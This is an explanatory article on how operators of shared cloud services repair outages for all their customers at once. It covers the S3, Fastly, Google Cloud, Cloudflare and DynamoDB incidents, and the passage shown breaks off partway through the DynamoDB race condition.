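# How cloud outages are repaired once for all users, from Amazon S3 in 2017 and Fastly in 2021 to hosted AI models

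## What a shared cloud service is and what it means to repair it once

Cloud computing means using computers, storage and software over a network from a company that owns and runs them. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, describes it as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, which customers can take up and give back with little effort. A shared service is one that a single company, the operator, runs for many organisations at once. Because the customers share the same machinery, one fault can stop the service for all of them. Only the operator can reach the broken part, and it can restore the service for every customer with one repair.

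A news site might keep its photographs in cloud storage, a service that holds files on the operator's machines and sends them out on request. One such service is Amazon S3, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In March 2026 AWS said that S3 held more than 500 trillion files and received over 200 million requests a second, from millions of customers. The photographs sit in a region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. AWS had 39 regions at that time, and AWS (2022) lists regions among the boundaries meant to keep a fault from spreading. A fault inside one region can still be very large. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes one example, the S3 outage of February 2017, which struck only that region.

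The site's pages reach readers through a content delivery network, a set of servers in many places that keep copies of pages and answer each reader from somewhere nearby. If that network returns errors, readers cannot open the site, even though the site's own server is working. Sharing the network also has a large benefit, because when the operator upgrades its machines, every customer gets the upgrade. According to the Web Almanac's *CDN* chapter for 2025, these networks adopted new versions of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, years before websites' own servers did.

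A configuration change alters a system's settings but not its program. The news site makes one when it tells the delivery network to keep copies of the front page for one minute instead of five. The operator's engineers also make such changes, for instance to change how traffic moves between their machines, and a bad one can affect every customer.

Operators also separate the control plane, the part of a service that configures and manages it, from the data plane, which handles users' requests. In a storage service, for example, AWS's *Control planes and data planes* counts creating a container for files as a control-plane action and fetching a file from it as a data-plane action. The control plane has more moving parts, so AWS expects it to fail more often. On election night, a control-plane failure might leave readers able to see the news site's photographs but its engineers unable to add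 servers for the extra traffic.

If the delivery network itself breaks, the site's staff can do little about it. In a single-point repair, the operator's engineers undo the fault, and the pages return for this site and every other customer without the customers having to do anything. In a replicated failure, the same fault occurs in many separately installed copies of a program, and each copy needs its own repair. This happened in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world.

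### From onset to permanent fix

The onset of an outage is when users first encounter errors or delays. Detection follows when the operator learns of the problem through automatic monitoring or complaints. Diagnosis identifies the change or component causing the failure. Mitigation restores service, even if the underlying defect remains. Full recovery comes later, once every affected function works normally and no delayed work remains. The permanent fix removes the defect itself and can come days after users stop noticing problems.

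Researchers divide the process in slightly different ways. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a collection of public incident reports, puts triage between detection and diagnosis. During triage, engineers judge how serious the problem is and choose a team to handle it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in services that run AI models, lists four stages: detection, diagnosis, mitigation and a final review. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) counts a response as complete once responders have mitigated the problem and verified that the mitigation worked. These schemes barely cover the period between mitigation and full recovery, which in a very large service can be the longest part of the outage.

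A small Gmail outage from April 2022, which Tran and colleagues use as a sample, fits the sequence well. Google's engineers had changed a configuration to improve performance, and at 14:30 Pacific time mail began to arrive late or not at all for some customers around the world. The engineers rolled the change back, and service was normal for everyone by 15:35. During the outage, Gmail had rejected some incoming messages and asked the sending systems to try again, so some mail presumably arrived after 15:35, but the published timeline doesn't show when the last of it arrived. For the longer term, Google planned to release such changes through staged rollouts, in which a change goes to a small share of machines first and spreads only if nothing breaks, instead of everywhere at once.

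In practice, engineers sometimes try remedies before they know the cause. Tran and colleagues describe mitigation as something engineers choose after identifying the cause, but *Failures and Fixes* describes a loop in which each attempted remedy, even a failed one, gives investigators new information. In one of its cases, a responder began returning to the previous version of the software but gave up after seeing errors there too. The previous version was sound, but bad data left in a cache (a temporary store) had made it look broken.

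A rollback returns software or settings to an earlier version known to work. It is quick and doesn't require a full understanding of the defect, but it may also remove good changes made in the same release. A kill switch turns off one feature everywhere without installing new software. AWS did something similar in October 2025. According to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, engineers switched off an automatic safety feature that was taking healthy equipment out of service, which ended the connection errors the feature had caused.

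A latent bug is a defect in running software that has no effect until particular conditions occur. The bug behind the June 2021 outage at Fastly, a content delivery network, arrived in a release that had begun 27 days earlier, according to Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*. When a latent bug causes an outage, the most recent change may be only the trigger, and undoing it can restore service without removing the bug.

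### How long an outage lasted

The Gmail outage lasted 65 minutes from onset to mitigation. Someone following Google's public status updates would have counted 26 minutes, from the first notice at 15:32, three minutes before service returned, to the all-clear at 15:58.

The gap grows with the size of the event. The AWS outage of October 2025 began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19 with a failure in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* calls it a 14-hour outage. Converge Digest, a trade publication reporting before AWS had released its full account, put the end at 3:01 PM the next day, a little over 15 hours after the start. AWS's later summary includes several other possible end points.

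| End point | Pacific time | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can connect to the database again | 2:40 AM, October 20 | 2 h 52 min |
| New virtual servers start normally | 1:50 PM, October 20 | 14 h 2 min |
| End of the event in AWS's summary | 2:20 PM, October 20 | 14 h 32 min |
| End of the event in Converge Digest | 3:01 PM, October 20 | 15 h 13 min |
| Last impaired data-warehouse clusters return | 4:05 AM, October 21 | 28 h 17 min |

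The row that matters depends on the customer. A company that needed only the database, and whose servers were already running, might have recovered before three in the morning, while one that had to start new servers could have waited until the afternoon. The table leaves out some later work, since AWS expected to keep filling gaps in the historical data of its call-centre service until October 28.

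The measured start of an outage can vary too. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a guide for engineers who keep large services running, measures an outage from when customers first feel the effect, even if the operator's monitoring missed it. An operator that measures from its own first alarm will report a shorter outage, and worse monitoring will make the reported time even shorter.

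Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a bank measures an incident's duration and its downtime separately. Duration runs from the moment the incident occurs until the bank resolves it. Downtime runs from the moment the service becomes fully or partly unavailable until it is back at its earlier level. If work has piled up in the meantime, downtime continues until the bank has delivered the delayed service. For example, if a payment system fails for 90 minutes and then needs another hour to work through the queue, the downtime is two and a half hours. That exceeds the regulation's two-hour threshold for services supporting critical functions, though 90 minutes would not have.

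### How much service was lost

Even a well-chosen duration treats an outage that hits everyone like one that hits a few. A simple measure of lost service corrects for this. Divide the outage into periods, multiply the share of users affected in each period by its length, and add up the results:

lost service = (share₁ × time₁) + (share₂ × time₂) + …

The result is expressed in minutes or hours of equivalent total outage. For example, a hypothetical service might fail for 80% of its users for 30 minutes. A repair then restores service for most of them, but 20% of all users still have trouble for the next hour, and 5% for two hours after that. The lost service is 24 + 12 + 6 = 42 minutes, although the outage lasted three and a half hours. An outage that stopped everybody for 50 minutes would have lost more service in less than a quarter of the time. Mitigating the first failure ten minutes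 sooner, with the rest unchanged, would have saved eight minutes of lost service, while preventing all the trouble in the last two hours would have saved only six.

Multiplying the result by the number of users gives user hours, a unit that European telecom regulators already use. The *Annual Report Telecom Security Incidents 2018* (2019), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that a million user hours can mean a million users cut off for one hour or two million for half an hour. With a million users, the hypothetical outage above comes to 700,000 user hours.

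Counting lost user hours instead of incidents changes which failures look important. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) recorded more major incidents in 2024 than in 2023 (188 against 156) but less than half as many lost user hours (1,743 million against 3,906 million). Cut cables were the most common technical cause in 2024 and led to 331 million lost user hours. Faulty software changes and updates caused fewer incidents but led to 515 million lost user hours.

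The measure is still rough, mainly because "affected" can mean many things. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) worked on this problem at Google in *Meaningful Availability*. Google's contracts for its office software counted a service as down when more than 5% of user requests failed, which treated an error rate of 5.1% the same as one of 99%. Counting failed requests instead distorts the measure in other ways, because the most active users send about a thousand times as many requests as the least active, and during an outage some people give up while some software retries rapidly. Hauer and colleagues instead used each user's own successful and failed requests to reconstruct that user's up time and down time, then added these up across users, giving each user equal weight.

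Their method needs logs that only the operator has. A single total also doesn't show how the downtime was spread over time. Ten seconds of failure at the start of every hour adds up to about six hours over three months, the same total as one outage lasting most of a working day. But users can get past the ten-second failures by retrying, and will hardly remember them.

### The operators' own accounts

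Outsiders know about these repairs mostly from post-mortems, the reports that operators publish about their own failures. AWS promises to publish one after events with broad and significant customer impact, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests, and to describe the scope, the contributing factors and the measures taken. Its list has 18 entries from April 2011 to October 2025. Because it covers only major failures, it is a poor guide to how ordinary faults go.

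Other operators publish more often but sometimes give much less detail. Tran and colleagues began with nine operators and dropped three (CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud) because most of their reports had too little detail on causes and remedies. They also left out AWS because it had so few reports, though they rated those highly. Many of the reports they collected from the remaining five were just notices that the problem was over. Screening left 950 usable reports, but they could not fill in a separate field for impact for any of the 120 from Microsoft Azure or the 144 from GitHub. An outsider calculating lost service will often have to guess the share of users affected.

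Operators choose what goes into a post-mortem and have an interest in looking competent, but their customers have their own logs and would notice a false start or end time. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) also traced the October outage independently, using ThousandEyes' own measurements of which services it could reach. The reported times of failure and recovery are therefore fairly reliable. Accounts of what happened inside the operator's systems are harder to check. AWS reports that its engineers had traced the October failure to the database's address records by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after onset, but nobody outside AWS could confirm that time. Promised improvements deserve the most caution, because operators usually publish a post-mortem before the changes are finished.

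## Undoing a bad configuration across a whole network

Fastly's delivery network failed on 8 June 2021, and its engineers restored it by disabling one customer's setting. During the outage, readers could not open The New York Times, the Guardian, Twitch, Reddit or the British government's homepage, all of which the Atlanta newspaper AJC listed as affected.

The latent bug had arrived in a software release that began on 12 May, and the customer triggered it by changing the setting. Rockwell, a Fastly executive, said the change was valid. A delivery network copies each customer's settings to servers in many places, because any of those servers may answer a request for that customer's pages. One customer's setting could therefore reach machines that served everyone else, and 85% of the network began to return errors. Rockwell did not describe the bug or the setting, so outsiders can't judge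 how easily a test would have found the bug, but he conceded that Fastly should have anticipated the failure.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 09:47 | Outage begins | 0 |
| 09:48 | Fastly's monitoring detects it | 1 min |
| 09:58 | Fastly posts a public notice | 11 min |
| 10:27 | Engineers identify the customer's setting | 40 min |
| 10:36 | Services begin to recover | 49 min |
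| 11:00 | Most services have recovered | 1 h 13 min |
| 12:35 | Fastly records the outage as mitigated | 2 h 48 min |
| 17:25 | Release of the permanent fix begins | 7 h 38 min |

Engineers spent 39 minutes finding the setting. They then disabled it, and services began to recover within nine minutes of the diagnosis, 49 minutes after the outage began. The bug stayed on Fastly's machines until the evening, but it was harmless as long as nobody entered the same setting again. Customers heard about the diagnosis late because, according to Fortune (2021), Fastly announced it about 45 minutes after its first notice. That would be around 10:43, when services had already been recovering for several minutes.

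Rockwell wrote that 95% of the network was operating normally within 49 minutes, or by 10:36, but in his timeline affected services only began to recover at 10:36. Both could be true if the percentage counts Fastly's own servers and the timeline counts customers' sites, but he didn't explain. The two accounts lead to different estimates of lost service. If 85% of users had trouble until 10:36 and only 5% from then until 12:35, the loss equals a 48-minute outage for every user. If half of the affected users were still waiting at 11:00, and recovery was steady before and after that, it equals about 77 minutes.

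### Three hours at Cloudflare

Diagnosis took much longer on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a delivery network that also protects its customers' sites from attack. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model calculates the score from a list of traits, called features. Because bots change their behaviour quickly, a database query produces a new file of features every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines.

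Prince (2025), Cloudflare's chief executive, traced the fault in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* to a change in the permissions on that database. The query asked for a table's columns by the table's name alone, and until that morning it had access to only one set of columns with that name. At 11:05 UTC engineers deployed a change that gave users explicit access to the underlying tables as well, and the query began to return duplicates. Cloudflare's software normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for no more than 200. When the file grew past that limit, the program that handled customers' traffic crashed, although it could in principle have carried on with the previous file. Prince gave no final count but described the file as doubled in size. Twice 60 is only 120, so either the file more than doubled or something else added to the count.

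Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. The query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good one if it ran elsewhere. Every five minutes the whole network could fail or recover, depending on which file had just gone out. Internal faults seldom look like this, so the engineers suspected that someone was flooding the network with traffic. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence, even though it runs on another company's machines so that it can stay up during an outage. Eventually every part of the cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad, and the network stayed down. The gradual rollout had protected nobody, because each file went to the whole network at once, and it had made the fault harder to recognise.

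The first errors appeared in customers' traffic at 11:28, and an automatic test caught them at 11:31. For the next hour and a half, engineers concentrated on an internal storage service, whose errors turned out to be a symptom. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 they routed the storage service around the failing software, which reduced the impact on products that relied on it. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and confirmed that an old one worked. By 14:30 they had a good file on machines around the world, and most traffic then flowed normally. Services fully recovered at 17:06, after engineers had restarted the remaining ones and dealt with a rush of people logging back in.

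Sending out the good file took about six minutes. Before that, the engineers had known the trigger for 47 minutes, from 13:37 to 14:24, without stopping it. Several teams were working on different remedies, and restoring an older file proved the fastest. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing such failures, adds that the company's own security systems had kept engineers from tools they needed, and that some internal systems had failed along with the network. Most customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings, for instance to move their site to another delivery network, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used a Cloudflare product that was down.

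The published durations differ even for this outage. *Code Orange* gives about two hours and ten minutes for the November failure, almost an hour less than the time in Prince's timeline between the first errors and the good file. Cloudflare didn't explain the figure, but it may have excluded the periods when a good file briefly restored the network.

### One channel for the fault and the repair

Cloudflare could replace a file across its network so quickly because it had built its systems to deliver settings fast. When a customer adds a security rule, for example, a component called Quicksilver carries the rule to 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. Cloudflare's engineers also use it for their own settings.

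A channel this fast can spread a bad setting across the network before anyone notices trouble on the first few machines and stops it. The damage then continues until engineers work out what to undo, and a fast channel does little to shorten that work. On 18 November, delivery took about six minutes of the three hours between the first errors and the main repair, so a channel twice as fast would have saved customers about three minutes. Sending the original file more slowly, with checks along the way, could have spared most customers the outage.

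Operators need the fast channel for repairs, so they can't slow down every change. But they can treat new settings differently from old ones, because a file that ran on every machine yesterday is much safer to send everywhere at once than a file that has never run anywhere. Cloudflare had long made this distinction for software, but in November it did not make it for settings.

### Releasing a change in stages

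Cloudflare releases new versions of its software several times a day by staged rollout. Before a release, the team responsible chooses measurements that will show whether it has worked, such as the share of requests that fail. The team also decides how far the release may spread at each step and how long to wait between steps. The new version first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then from a small share of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and then from larger shares. At every step, the system automatically checks the measurements and widens the release if they are within their limits. Otherwise, it restores the old version without waiting for an engineer, and can page the team.

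The benefit is easy to calculate for a simple fault. Suppose a service has 10 million users, and a change breaks it completely for everyone the change reaches. Noticing the problem and rolling back takes 15 minutes, however many users have the new version.

| Share of users with the change when it fails | Users exposed | User hours lost | Equivalent total outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 25,000 | 9 seconds |
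| 10% | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 1.5 minutes |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 15 minutes |

An operator that stops a bad release at 1% of users loses a hundredth of the service it would have lost by releasing to everyone, even if its engineers take just as long to fix the problem.

Real faults are often harder to catch. A fault that breaks the service for one user in 10,000 would hit about ten people at the 1% stage and a hundred at the 10% stage. Ten people's errors can easily go unnoticed among the ordinary errors of 100,000 users, and the release would then continue until a thousand people had lost the service. Slow faults can also get through. If each stage lasts half an hour and a fault takes 45 minutes to appear, 10% of users already have the change when the first machines fail. If it takes two hours, everyone has it. Longer stages would catch more of these faults but would also delay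 every good release.

A latent bug can pass every stage of a rollout, however slow, if nothing triggers it. To catch the bug behind its outage, Fastly would have had to test in advance the customer setting that triggered it, or roll out customers' settings gradually too, so that the first errors stayed on a few servers.

### Google's red button

Google ran into the same weakness on 12 June 2025 in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and whether the customer is within its quota. On 29 May Google had added a feature to the program with some care, one region at a time. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. According to the report, the new code would run only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout,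 so the release reached every region without anyone having seen the new code work.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields went into the database that Service Control reads. Google had rolled out the faulty code in stages, but its systems copied the policy around the world within seconds because quotas apply globally. In each region, Service Control tried to use the missing values, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

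The engineers who wrote the feature had included a kill switch, which Google calls a red button. Staff began work within two minutes of the start of the incident and found the cause within ten. The switch was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes, and staff had finished sending it to every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. Recovery in the large us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database.

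The switch saved Google from writing, testing and releasing a correction while its cloud was down. Google still needed half an hour after the diagnosis to complete the rollout, about evenly split between preparing the switch and distributing it. The disruption could last much longer for users. Ventrata reported trouble with customers' orders and payments an hour after the outage began, and declared its own services fully restored after four hours. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), from a company that tracks operators' status pages, lists the incident as open for seven hours and 27 minutes.

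Google regretted not using a feature flag, which keeps a new feature off by default and lets engineers turn it on for one group after another, in Google's case starting with internal projects. The kill switch could only shorten the outage after it had begun everywhere, but a flag could have limited how many customers it reached. Google believed that with a flag it would have caught the bug before the feature reached any customer.

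After the outage, Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags and to copy global data in steps, with time to check it. It also planned to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through if one of its checks breaks. This is an easy choice for quota checks, where the risk is that some customers briefly exceed their allowance, but a harder one for permission checks, because letting a request through unchecked could expose someone's data.

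### Why security settings skip the stages

When researchers disclose a vulnerability in widely used software, attackers quickly start trying to exploit it. A delivery network can protect the sites behind it with a firewall rule before their owners update the software. This happened in December 2025 with React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare observed more than a billion attempts to exploit the flaw in the first 11 days, or around four million an hour, according to the company's podcast, This Week in NET. At that rate, if a protective rule took four hours to roll out in stages, up to 16 million attempts could arrive before it covered everyone. Many would be aimed at sites that didn't use React, but one successful attempt is enough to compromise a vulnerable site.

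Bot detection has a milder version of the problem. Cloudflare makes a new feature file every five minutes, so a file that spent an hour in staged rollout would be twelve versions old by the time it reached the last machines.

Many firewall rules can wait, though. In a list of scheduled changes, Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 March that it would release several new rules on 6 April, set only to log the requests they matched. Logging lets engineers see which harmless requests a rule would block before it blocks any. This stages the rule's effect, even though the rule itself goes to everybody. Cloudflare treats emergencies differently. Its *WAF Release* (2026) for 17 July announced a rule to block attacks that had already begun, and the company published further emergency rules in October.

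The argument for speed therefore applies to only a fairly small set of changes. Cloudflare wrote in *Code Orange* that nearly instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Before December 2025, however, any change an engineer sent through its global configuration system skipped staged rollout, whether or not it was urgent.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, 17 days after the feature-file outage, Cloudflare's network failed again (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had been trying to protect customers from the React vulnerability. The company's firewall held the first 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and they wanted to raise this to one megabyte, the default limit in a common React-based framework. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers'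 traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they decided to turn it off.

They did this with a kill switch, which the global configuration system sent to every server within seconds. On servers with an older version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program, the switch correctly skipped the test rules. The program then tried to read the results of those rules, found none, and returned an error for the customer's request. The bug had been there for years. Engineers had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents and followed their written procedure this time, but they had never applied it to a rule that starts another set of rules.

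The switch had reached all machines by 08:48 UTC, a minute after the change began. Automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was normal by 09:12. Sites that ran on the older program and used a particular set of firewall rules failed almost completely, and these accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Losing that share for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing all traffic for seven minutes. As in November, the reversal took almost no time to spread, and engineers spent nearly all of the outage finding the fault and deciding what to do.

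Cloudflare raised the inspection limit in stages, although that change was urgent and meant to protect customers. The harm came from a non-urgent change, the shutdown of an unneeded tool, which Cloudflare applied everywhere at once. Cloudflare later had to lower the limit as well, because inspecting up to a megabyte of each request made existing rules block too many harmless requests. It went back to 128 kilobytes for its large business customers and offered paying customers the higher limit on request.

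The December outage also exposed a risk of kill switches. A rollback returns software to a state in which it has already run, but a kill switch creates a new state, in which other code may depend on the disabled part. Operators can reduce this risk by trying their kill switches in tests, or on a few machines, before an emergency. Cloudflare could have done so, since the work on the test tool was not urgent.

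Cloudflare was running both the old and new versions of the program only because it hadn't finished moving its customers, and in each outage this happened to limit the damage. In November, customers on the new version received error pages, while those on the old one got wrong bot scores but no errors. In December, the new version was unaffected because it was written in a programming language that rules out the kind of mistake behind that outage.

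### Cloudflare's programme and the February outage

After the November outage, Cloudflare told customers it would prevent single updates from causing such widespread failures. It had not finished this work when another outage occurred on 5 December, and it believed the planned changes would have helped. Two weeks later it published *Code Orange*, a programme it put ahead of all other engineering work. Settings would go through the same stages, checks and automatic rollback as software. Programs would fall back on sensible defaults when they received bad input. Engineers would get emergency access to the tools they needed when the normal login systems were down. Cloudflare expected to reach these goals by the end of March 2026.

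Two configuration failures came before that date. On 22 January, Cloudflare's Miami site announced internal routes to neighbouring networks because of a faulty routing policy, which was confined to that site (Cloudflare, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, 2026). The more serious failure, on 20 February, resulted from the programme itself.

Some of Cloudflare's customers own blocks of internet addresses and ask Cloudflare to announce them to other networks, which then send traffic for those addresses to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, other networks no longer have a route for that traffic. Removing a block at a customer's request had been a manual task. *Code Orange* was supposed to replace risky manual work with automatic procedures, so engineers wrote a job to regularly find and delete the blocks awaiting removal. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20,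 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the job requested blocks with the label "pending_delete" but left the label's value empty. The server ignored the empty value and returned every block, and the job started deleting them all.

Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a job that changed customers' data on its own. Their test environment also lacked data realistic enough to reveal the mistake. The job began at 17:56 UTC and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, when an engineer stopped it at 18:46. At that rate, about 22 blocks a minute, it would have withdrawn every block about three and a quarter hours after it started.

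Tuber and Trumic said the damage was limited because the change took effect step by step. They were right, but this was because the job took time to work through a long list, not because the rollout was staged. No automatic check ran between one block and the next. Cloudflare first responded to the failures at 18:13. If an automatic check had stopped the job then, around 370 blocks would have been lost instead of 1,100.

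Stopping the job didn't bring the blocks back, because the job had deleted records as well as withdrawn announcements. Most affected customers still had their other settings and could announce their addresses again through the control panel, which Cloudflare advised them to do at 19:19. This part of the repair therefore depended on customers acting themselves. Cloudflare restored about 800 blocks itself at around 20:20. For the remaining 300, the job had also removed the links between the addresses and the Cloudflare products that used them. Engineers had to put these links back on every machine in the network, which took from 21:08 to 23:03.

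Customers couldn't always restore service themselves. Laravel (2026), which runs a hosting service on addresses of this kind, tried to announce its blocks again at about 19:40 and found them locked. Cloudflare acknowledged the problem at 20:50, and Laravel was fully reachable again at 21:57, after an outage of roughly three and a quarter hours.

Tuber and Trumic gave the length of the outage as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter. Cloudflare (2026) announced the return of the last blocks on its live status page at 23:38. If we count each block equally and ignore customers who restored their own, the outage was equivalent to about 42 minutes of total failure for the owners of these addresses. Only six of those minutes had accumulated when an engineer stopped the job, and the rest came from the slow repair. Cloudflare was already building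 a system to save snapshots of its settings and return to a good one almost immediately, but hadn't yet put it into use.

According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident, though the impact was smaller than that of Cloudflare's previous outages. Automating manual steps prevents mistakes by tired engineers, but it also allows a single error to repeat hundreds of times. The programme's principle that changes should spread under automatic checks was still sound, but Cloudflare had put the automation into service before the checks meant to contain it.

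In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. A new internal system, Snapstone, releases changes to settings in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. It can handle a data file like the one that failed in November or a control like the one that failed in December. If a program receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one where possible. Otherwise it lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever Cloudflare has judged less harmful for that product. Engineers also set up backup access to 18 essential services and practised using it on 7 April in a drill with more than 200 people.

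Cloudflare now stages its internal settings "in most cases", which leaves room for exceptions, and it is the only source for how well the new system works. Outside evidence is thin but so far favourable. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), published on 3 December, includes only one Cloudflare failure, from February. That suggests Cloudflare had no outage on the scale of November 2025 in the about seven months after the programme ended. But Prince had described the November outage as the company's worst since 2019, and Cloudflare had gone six years without stopping most of its core traffic while its settings still skipped the stages. Seven months without such an outage would not have been unusual even without the new system.

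## Restarting a very large system and clearing its backlog

Fastly and Google ended their outages by disabling one setting or feature. Amazon S3's engineers could not do that on 28 February 2017, because a command had removed servers that supported two parts of the storage service, and both parts needed a full restart.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the outage began while engineers were investigating why S3's billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 AM Pacific time, one of them followed a written procedure and ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. The engineer had permission to do this but mistyped one of the inputs, so the command removed more servers than intended, including some that supported two other subsystems.

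The index subsystem records every file in the region and its location. S3 needs it whenever a customer reads, lists, stores or deletes a file. The placement subsystem finds space for new files. S3 needs it only to store files, but the placement subsystem can't work properly unless the index is working.

AWS had built S3 to keep running when a significant share of its servers failed, and its engineers routinely removed and replaced servers. This time the loss was so large that both subsystems needed a full restart. AWS didn't explain why the remaining servers couldn't keep running while engineers added others. It did mention safety checks on the index's records during the restart, so perhaps engineers could no longer assume that the records were intact.

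A rollback would not have helped, because the fault was not in S3's software or settings. Engineers could put the missing servers back, but that alone did not get the two subsystems running.

| Stage | Pacific time | Time since the command |
|---|---|---|
| Command removes the servers | 9:37 AM | 0 |
| AWS can update its status page again | 11:37 AM | 2 h |
| Reading, listing and deleting files begin to work | 12:26 PM | 2 h 49 min |
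| Index fully recovered | 1:18 PM | 3 h 41 min |
| Storing new files works, and S3 is back to normal | 1:54 PM | 4 h 17 min |

Storing files was the last function to return because the placement subsystem needed a working index. A news site with its photographs in S3 could have started showing them to readers again after 2 hours and 49 minutes, but its editors might have waited almost an hour and a half longer to upload new ones.

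The restart took longer than AWS expected. S3 had grown enormously, and engineers had not completely restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years, so nobody had a recent measurement of how long it would take. A rehearsal in a live region would itself have caused an outage. Checking the index's records also took time. Skipping the checks might have brought S3 back sooner, but a wrong record could have left a customer unable to find a file or given them the wrong one.

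Other AWS services in the region depended on S3, so customers also had trouble starting new virtual servers, using disks that needed data from copies stored in S3, and running programs on request with Lambda. Some of these services had built up a backlog and recovered after 1:54 PM, though AWS didn't publish when. The 4 hours and 17 minutes therefore cover only the recovery of S3 itself, not of every service that customers used.

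For the first two hours, AWS couldn't change the status of individual services on its public status page, because the tool for editing the page depended on S3. Staff posted on Twitter and in a banner on the page instead. AWS later changed the tool to run in several regions.

### Slower removal and smaller cells

AWS changed the removal tool to remove servers more slowly and to stop before any subsystem falls below its minimum capacity. Suppose a subsystem has 100 servers and needs 70, and an engineer who wants to remove 5 types 50 by mistake. A tool that removes one server a minute gives staff half an hour to notice before the subsystem has too few servers. With the minimum in place, the tool stops at 70 even if nobody notices. Cloudflare's deletion job in February 2026 worked slowly but had no such limit, and it ran for 50 minutes.

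These changes deal with mistaken commands, but a subsystem can also lose servers in a power failure, so AWS also wanted faster restarts. To get them, it relied mainly on cells, which are complete, independent copies of a service that each handle a fixed share of the customers or data. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. A thin routing layer sends each request to the right cell. If ten cells share 100 requests equally and one cell fails, the other 90 requests go through as usual. The S3 team had already divided parts of the service into cells and planned to divide the index further later in 2017, but it started that work immediately after the outage.

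Dividing a service into cells reduces the total user hours lost only if each cell fails less often or recovers faster than the undivided service. If an undivided service with a million users takes four hours to restart, each failure loses four million user hours. With ten equal cells, the failure of one affects 100,000 users and loses 400,000 user hours. But if each cell fails as often as the undivided service did, there are ten times as many failures, and the total loss is the same. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* acknowledges this, and bases its argument for higher availability on cells failing less often and recovering faster. If each cell restarts in one hour instead of four, ten failures lose one million user hours in total.

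Cells can recover faster because engineers have fewer machines to examine and repair. Cells also have a maximum size, so the operator expands by adding cells instead of enlarging old ones. A restart time that engineers measure in a test should therefore still hold a few years later. The S3 team lacked such a measurement in 2017.

Cells help only with faults that stay inside them. A command that selects servers by their function could remove machines from every cell at once, and a broken routing layer would cut customers off from working cells. The AWS outage of October 2025 began at one such shared point, the name that programs throughout a region use to find a database.

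### The empty address record

To connect to DynamoDB, AWS's database service, a program first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates it into a numerical address. If DNS has no address for that name, the program can't connect, even if the database is healthy.

DynamoDB's addresses change constantly because AWS keeps adding capacity and avoiding broken equipment. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests over the database's servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two programs manage the addresses. The Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive traffic and how much. The Enactor then changes the DNS records to match the plan.

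AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so that a local failure can't stop the updates. The copies work independently, and a lock lets only one of them change a given set of records at a time. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but DynamoDB's own team keeps its lock in DNS so that it still works when DynamoDB is down.

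The bug was a race condition, a defect that appears only when programs running at the same time act in an unlucky order. The order on 19 October was roughly as follows, with invented plan numbers:

1. Enactor A takes plan 100 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use. It starts updating DynamoDB's records but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B takes plan 150 and quickly applies it to all the records.
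3. Enactor A finally reaches the record for the region's main name. It doesn't repeat its earlier check, so it replaces plan 150 with plan 100.
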